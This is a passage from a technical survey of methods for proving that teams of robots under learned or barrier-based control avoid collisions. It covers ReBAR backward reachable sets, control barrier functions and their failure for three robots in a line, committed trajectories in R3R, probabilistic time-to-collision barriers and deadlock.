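Neither theorem rules out verifying a particular program, and restricting the programs can make a general method possible. Gordon represents each robot's plan as a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Such a plan cannot contain an unlimited background computation, so a search through all reachable states always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Gordon's robots may change their plans by learning, and they repeat the check after each change unless that kind of change has been proven to preserve the required property.

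A run-time monitor like the one for cars also avoids the problem, because it checks actions the program has already chosen instead of predicting them. On the eight-cell grid, a monitor can make a robot stay where it is instead of driving anticlockwise or into an occupied cell. The robots then never collide, whatever software they run, but the monitor cannot ensure that they reach their destinations. A robot with unlimited memory might wait for a background computation to finish before driving on. If the computation never finishes, the robot blocks the lane forever, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether this will happen.

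## Robot teams with learned policies, and when safe pairs make a safe team

Robots that move continuously under the control of neural networks can be in infinitely many states, so a search through finitely many states cannot cover them all. A designer can instead calculate with whole sets of states, working either forward or backward, as the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes. A forward reachable set contains every state that the robots can reach from a given set of starting states. A backward reachable set contains every state from which they can reach a given region, such as the set of collision states.

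### Working backwards from a collision

Forward sets work badly for a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. To keep the calculation manageable, programs usually enclose the set in a convex shape, which contains every point between any two of its points. A convex shape that contains the routes on both sides also contains the obstacle, so the program reports a possible collision even if there is none. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) demonstrates this with a robot that drives past a stationary one. The robots don't collide in any simulated run, but the forward sets overlap the stationary robot.

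Their own method, ReBAR, works backwards from the collision. It ignores where in the arena the robots meet and considers only the position $p$ of one robot relative to the other. In the main test, each robot has a radius of 0.5 units, and the collision region $C$ is the square in which both coordinates of $p$ lie between −1 and 1. ReBAR looks for all relative positions from which the two networks could drive the robots into $C$ in one time step. This set can have an irregular shape, so the program encloses it in a polygon. For each of several directions $a$, it calculates

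$$b=\min\; a\cdot p_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_{t+1}\in C,$$

where the networks determine how $p_t$ becomes $p_{t+1}$. Every dangerous position then satisfies $a\cdot p\ge b$, so all of them lie on one side of a line. The lines for all directions together bound the polygon $P$.

The solver minimizes over all permitted positions and velocities of the robots and all measurement errors up to a set limit. It treats each hidden neuron as either on or off. With these settings fixed, the remaining equations are linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Apart from rounding errors, the solver finds the true minimum, so the polygon leaves out no dangerous position.

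If $P$ lies entirely inside $C$, the robots can only collide in the next step if they are already colliding. Two robots that start outside $C$ are therefore outside it after one step, and by induction after every later step. The robot that drives past a stationary one passes this test. The two routes do no harm here, because neither leads into $C$. (The network's output varies continuously, so a start between the two routes probably leaves the robot stuck in front of the obstacle, which the proof permits.)

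### Results for two robots and for ten

For the main test, Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established rule for avoiding other robots. Each network sets its robot's velocity directly and can move it by up to 1 unit per step along each axis. Measured positions may be off by up to 0.5 units per coordinate, which equals a robot's radius.

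The networks imitated the rule closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001, but did not pass. The polygon extends beyond $C$ where robot 2 is to the lower right of robot 1. From there the robots tend to head towards each other, because robot 2's goal is to the upper left of robot 1's. Two million random simulations also produced collisions from part of this area. The polygon contains all of those positions and some others, which may be dangerous positions that the simulations missed or safe ones included because a convex polygon fills in any gaps.

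The calculation took 11 seconds, or 10 seconds for a version in which the networks control acceleration. While the robots are moving, a much simpler program can check in 1.4 milliseconds whether their approximate current position could lie in the polygon. In two examples with the robots at least 1.5 units apart horizontally, the program warned of a possible collision in the next step when robot 2 was to the lower right, and ruled one out when it was to the upper left. A warning one step ahead may be too late for a robot that needs several steps to brake, so the researchers also calculated polygons for up to five steps.

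They then tried teams of up to ten robots, whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Checking each pair took 201 to 322 seconds. Ten robots form 45 pairs, which would take up to four hours to check one after another, or less than six minutes on 45 computers in parallel. These robots had not learned to avoid each other, and random simulations confirmed some of the dangerous positions that the method found. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation is feasible for ten robots, but it does not give an example of a team proven safe.

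### What the pairwise lemma needs

Dong and colleagues prove that if every pair in a team passes the test, no two robots in the team ever collide. In general, though, robots that are safe in pairs can still collide in a group. Suppose robot B moves directly away from any robot that gets close. B is safe with A alone and with C alone. But if A approaches from the left while C stands close by on the right, B moves into C.

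The lemma excludes this case because each network receives the positions of all robots, and the test of each pair allows the other robots to be anywhere. When the solver tests B and C, it can place A where it makes B move towards C, so it finds the collision and the pair fails. The lemma would not hold if the designer tested each pair in an otherwise empty arena.

The test of B and C also makes no assumption about how A chooses its actions. If the manufacturer replaces one robot's network in a team of ten, it has to repeat only the nine tests that involve that robot, and the other 36 remain valid. Adding an eleventh robot is harder, because it changes the input of every network.

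The other assumptions are stricter. The policies must be fixed networks without memory, and the robots must stay within the range of states that the solver covered. As on the grid, the proof also does not rule out collisions between time steps. For example, the speed limit allows one robot to get in one step from 1.01 units to the right of the other to 1.01 units above it. Both relative positions are outside $C$, but halfway through the step the centres are only 0.71 units apart, less than the robots' diameter of 1 unit.

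Later work has relaxed some of these restrictions for single robots. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate backward sets for nonlinear motion. They enclose the true set from outside, as ReBAR does, and also approximate it from inside. Every state in the inner approximation leads to the unsafe region, so it is a counterexample rather than a possible false alarm. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers networks with memory. It checks collision avoidance for a single robot, but its test with several robots is whether they push a box together. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists multi-agent systems, policies with memory and long time horizons among the open challenges.

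Each ReBAR test covers infinitely many starting positions but only one joint policy. If a fleet uses five different networks, 15 tests cover every possible pair, including pairs in which both robots use the same network. With an infinite set of networks, testing each pair would never finish.

### Control barrier functions

An infinite policy set again needs a limit on the robots' actions, like the control envelopes for cars. A control barrier function sets this limit with a number $h(x)$ that measures how much safety margin is left in state $x$. The margin must never become negative. If $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot takes action $u$, the robot may take only actions for which

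$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, at least one available action must satisfy this condition in every state where $h$ is zero or more.

The safety proof takes one line. If the condition always holds, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t}h\right)=e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h+\gamma h\right)\ge 0.$$

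The product $e^{\gamma t}h$ never decreases, so $h$ at time $t$ is at least $e^{-\gamma t}$ times its starting value. $h$ therefore stays positive if it starts positive. The condition thus defines a control envelope, and the proof covers every policy inside it.

In *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) use a barrier for robots that need time to brake. Two robots at a distance $d$ approach each other at a closing speed $c$ and must stay at least $D$ apart. If they can together reduce the closing speed at a rate $A$, the barrier is

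$$h=\sqrt{2A(d-D)}-c.$$

The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time, so $h$ is the speed they have to spare. When the robots drive straight at each other, the square root shrinks at the rate $Ac/\sqrt{2A(d-D)}$. If they brake so that the closing speed falls at a rate $r$, the barrier condition becomes

$$r\ge\frac{Ac}{\sqrt{2A(d-D)}}-\gamma h.$$

Suppose each robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so $A$ is 2. They must stay 1 metre apart, are now 3 metres apart, and approach each other at 2 metres per second. They could still stop from 2.83 metres per second, so $h$ is 0.83. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, they must together brake at 0.59 metres per second squared or more. When $h$ reaches zero, they must brake as hard as they can. While $h$ is positive, the distance cannot fall to $D$, because at that distance a positive $h$ means that the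 robots are moving apart. (Wu and colleagues use $\gamma h^3$ instead of $\gamma h$, which leads to the same conclusion.)

In practice, a filter much like the shield for cars enforces the condition by replacing a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Some planners only penalize dangerous plans, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. For example, the planner in *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes plans whose forward reachable sets bring the robots too close together.

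For complicated robots, researchers often train a neural network as $h$ and penalize it whenever it violates the barrier condition at a sampled state. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that this training alone does not make the network a certificate.

### Three robots that cannot avoid a violation

Wu and colleagues prove that for a single pair of robots, some action always satisfies the braking barrier, provided the designer has not overestimated how hard the robots can brake. This guarantee fails for three robots, because in some states all three pairs have a positive margin but two of the robots will come too close whatever the three do.

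Suppose robots A, B and C are in a line, and each can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared along the line and across it. B stands still in the middle. A is 1.083 metres to its left and C is 1.083 metres to its right, and both drive towards B at 0.5 metres per second. All robots must stay at least 1 metre apart, so A and C can each get only 8.3 centimetres closer to B.

If A brakes while B moves away from it, the gap between them shrinks by only 6.3 centimetres, which is safe. The same applies to C and B. The margin $h$ is about 0.08 metres per second for both pairs, and larger for the pair A and C. But B cannot move away from A without moving towards C. If B stays where it is, A and C each need 12.5 centimetres to stop.

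No manoeuvre can keep B at least 1 metre from both A and C. After half a second, A and C are at most 1.917 metres apart along the line, even if both brake fully. This is less than the 2 metres B needs between them, so if B stays there, it is within 0.96 metres of one of them along the line. No robot can move more than 12.5 centimetres sideways in that time, which increases the distance to at most 0.99 metres. If B tried to slip past A or C, it would come within 25 centimetres of it.

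The failure occurs because B has an acceleration that keeps it safe from each neighbour, but no single acceleration that keeps it safe from both. Safe pairs make a safe team only if each robot has one action that satisfies all its pairs at once. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that action is full braking, which satisfies every requirement on a car. In the roundabout policy, it is holding the vehicle's disc still, which is always possible. ReBAR avoids the problem by checking the one action that each network actually takes.

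A designer might try to solve the problem by assuming that the robots brake more weakly than they really do. Suppose the barriers count on only a fraction $\theta$ of each robot's true braking strength $\bar a$. In a line of $m$ robots there are $m-1$ gaps, and each relies on a combined braking of $2\theta\bar a$. But only the two robots at the ends can change the total length of the line, and they can brake at no more than $2\bar a$ together. Wu and colleagues show that unavoidable violations remain possible whenever

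$$\theta(m-1)>1.$$

Four robots are enough when $\theta$ is one half, and it takes twelve when $\theta$ is one tenth. No fixed reduction works for teams of every size.

They also measured how often such conflicts matter in a simulated warehouse, where robots carry loads among people who ignore them. They counted a violation whenever a robot came closer than the required distance, such as 1 metre between a drone and a person, even if the two did not touch. Every 40-second episode contained a violation without the filter, compared with 20 to 70 percent of episodes with it, and the highest figure was for a team of 32 robots. In the median case, the deepest intrusion was 10 to 17 percent of the required distance. In more than half of the violations, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began.

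The researchers examined 466 violations, and all of them began within a second after some robot faced requirements that it could meet individually but not together. This matches their theorem that safety can be lost only after such a conflict. When they trained a policy with the filter in place, the share of episodes with a violation fell to between 11 and 65 percent.

### Committed trajectories

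R3R, a method by Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), keeps robots out of unsafe positions like that of the three robots in a line by requiring each robot to have a complete safe plan at all times. This plan, called its committed trajectory, starts with some motion towards the goal and ends with a backup manoeuvre that the robot can continue forever. For a vehicle that cannot stop, the backup is to fly in a small circle, much like the reserved disc of the roundabout policy.

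To make progress, a robot regularly looks for a new plan. It may commit to the new plan only if the plan avoids all obstacles and the committed trajectories of all its neighbours, and if its backup area stays clear of theirs. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, which is still safe because every neighbour that has replanned since then had to avoid it. Any kind of planner can propose the motion, including a neural network, because the robot checks every plan before committing to it.

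This still requires a robot to know which others are near enough to matter. Vielmetti and colleagues therefore allow only plans that stay within a distance $R_{\text{plan}}$ of the place where the robot made them. Suppose robot 2 is making a new plan, while robot 1 is following an older one. Robot 1 and every point on its plan are within $R_{\text{plan}}$ of the place where it made the plan, so it will never be more than $2R_{\text{plan}}$ from where it is now. Robot 2 will move at most $R_{\text{plan}}$. If they have to stay $\delta$ apart, they can only conflict if their current distance is less than

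$$R_{\text{comm}}=3R_{\text{plan}}+\delta.$$

A robot that can communicate over this distance hears from every robot that its new plan could affect. In the simulations, a communication range of 16 units and a separation of 0.5 allowed plans of up to 5.16 units.

The researchers simulated up to 128 vehicles flying at constant speed, running nine scenarios five times each, and saw no violation. Even if all 45 runs came from one distribution, the zero-failure bound would show only that violations occur in less than about 6 percent of runs, so the safety claim depends on the proof. They also tested a planner that optimizes over a limited time horizon and has no backup. With 16 robots and a communication range of 2 units, its safety rate was 37.5 percent, because robots reached states with no safe solution.

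The proof assumes that the vehicles follow their plans exactly and exchange them instantly, and that no two neighbours replan at the same moment. If two did, each could check its new plan against the other's old one, and the two new plans could then lead to a collision.

In *Distributed Model Predictive Control with Connectivity-based Contracts* (Geurts, Saccani and colleagues, 2026), robots agree on regions instead of exact trajectories. At each time step, every robot receives a region for each moment of its plan and may choose any motion that stays inside those regions. The regions keep the robots apart but close enough to communicate. Each plan must end in a steady state that the robot can hold, which serves as the backup. All robots must communicate synchronously, whereas R3R lets them replan at different times. The researchers also tested the scheme on miniature cars.

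### A backup that works only with some probability

If wind or other disturbances can push a robot off any plan, no plan is safe with certainty. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, therefore aim for a limit on the probability of a collision. Their barrier is based on the time $\tau$ until two robots would collide, and a critical time $\tau_c$ that a robot needs for an emergency manoeuvre:

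$$B=e^{\tau_c-\tau}.$$

Here a large value means danger, and $B$ reaches 1 when only the critical time is left. Since a disturbance can raise $B$ at any moment, the controller limits how fast $B$ rises on average. The allowed average rate is $-\alpha B+\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If $B$ starts at $B_0$ and $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, the probability that $B$ reaches 1 within a time $T$ is at most

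$$1-(1-B_0)e^{-\beta T}.$$

With the values from the first experiment, $B_0=0.1$ and $\beta=0.018$ per second, the limit is 25 percent for ten seconds and 69 percent for a minute. Unlike an invariant, the guarantee gets weaker the longer the robots drive. The limit for a team is the sum of the limits for all its pairs. The theorem also requires one joint action that satisfies the conditions for all pairs, which may not exist.

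A backup policy can lower the probability of a collision. When the time to collision falls to $\tau_c$, the robots switch to an emergency manoeuvre that succeeds with probability at least $p_B$. The researchers multiply the limit on the collision probability by $1-p_B$, so a backup that works nine times out of ten reduces a limit of 25 percent to 2.5 percent. They suggest estimating $p_B$ in advance with random simulations. The guarantee then depends on sampling again, and on whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. Their proof also applies $p_B$ only once per pair. If a pair has three independent emergencies in one run, a backup with a 90 percent success rate has a 27 percent chance of failing at least once.

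The calculation also assumes that a backup manoeuvre for one pair does not violate the barrier condition for any other pair, whatever the other robots do. B cannot satisfy this because it is in the middle of the line, so any move away from A takes it towards C.

The first experiment resembled the crossing of A and B. One robot could only speed up or slow down, while another crossed its path at constant speed. The researchers calculated the time to collision for the worst case, in which the other robot chases the first at full speed, and trained a neural network to estimate it quickly. The theoretical limit does not account for the network's errors. Using this estimate, the robot avoided a collision in 92 percent of 1,000 runs and reached its goal in 63 percent. A barrier based on the angle of approach avoided collisions in 98 percent of runs, but the robot reached its goal in only 6 percent.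 Another barrier avoided collisions in only 62 percent of runs, although its theoretical minimum was 75 percent. The researchers conclude that this barrier's condition could not always be satisfied.

### Assumptions, progress and deadlock

The four kinds of guarantee differ most in what a robot has to know about the others.

| Guarantee | Information needed | Motion and disturbances | Other robots |
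|---|---|---|---|
| Backward sets for networks | Approximate states of all robots | Linear motion in time steps, limited measurement errors | For each pair, both use the tested networks |
| Braking barriers | States and braking strengths of everything nearby | Known acceleration limits, continuous control | Robots use the same filter, and people accelerate within a limit |
| Committed trajectories | Complete plans of all neighbours, without delay | Known motion, no disturbances | All follow the planning rules |
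| Time-to-collision barrier | States of the other robots | Random disturbances of known strength | All pair conditions hold at once |

None of the four ensures that robots reach their goals. With R3R, all vehicles reached their goals in eight of the nine scenarios. In the other, which had 128 vehicles, 3 percent failed, or about four per run, because vehicles in a crowded area blocked each other. New plans also failed more often as vehicle density increased, so robots had to fall back on their old ones.

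When the filter in Wu and colleagues' warehouse treated every load as hazardous and kept it farther from people, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 22 to 16 percent. But the robots made only 66 percent as many ordinary deliveries.

A barrier filter can also cause a deadlock, for example when two robots meet head-on and each brakes for the other. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) address this with a table of numbers that specifies how much each robot yields to each of the others. They derive conditions that exclude deadlock, both on this table and on the motion the robots would choose without the filter. Their filter may violate the barrier condition by a limited amount. Part of this violation is unavoidable because robots can brake only so hard, and a larger safety margin compensates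 for it.
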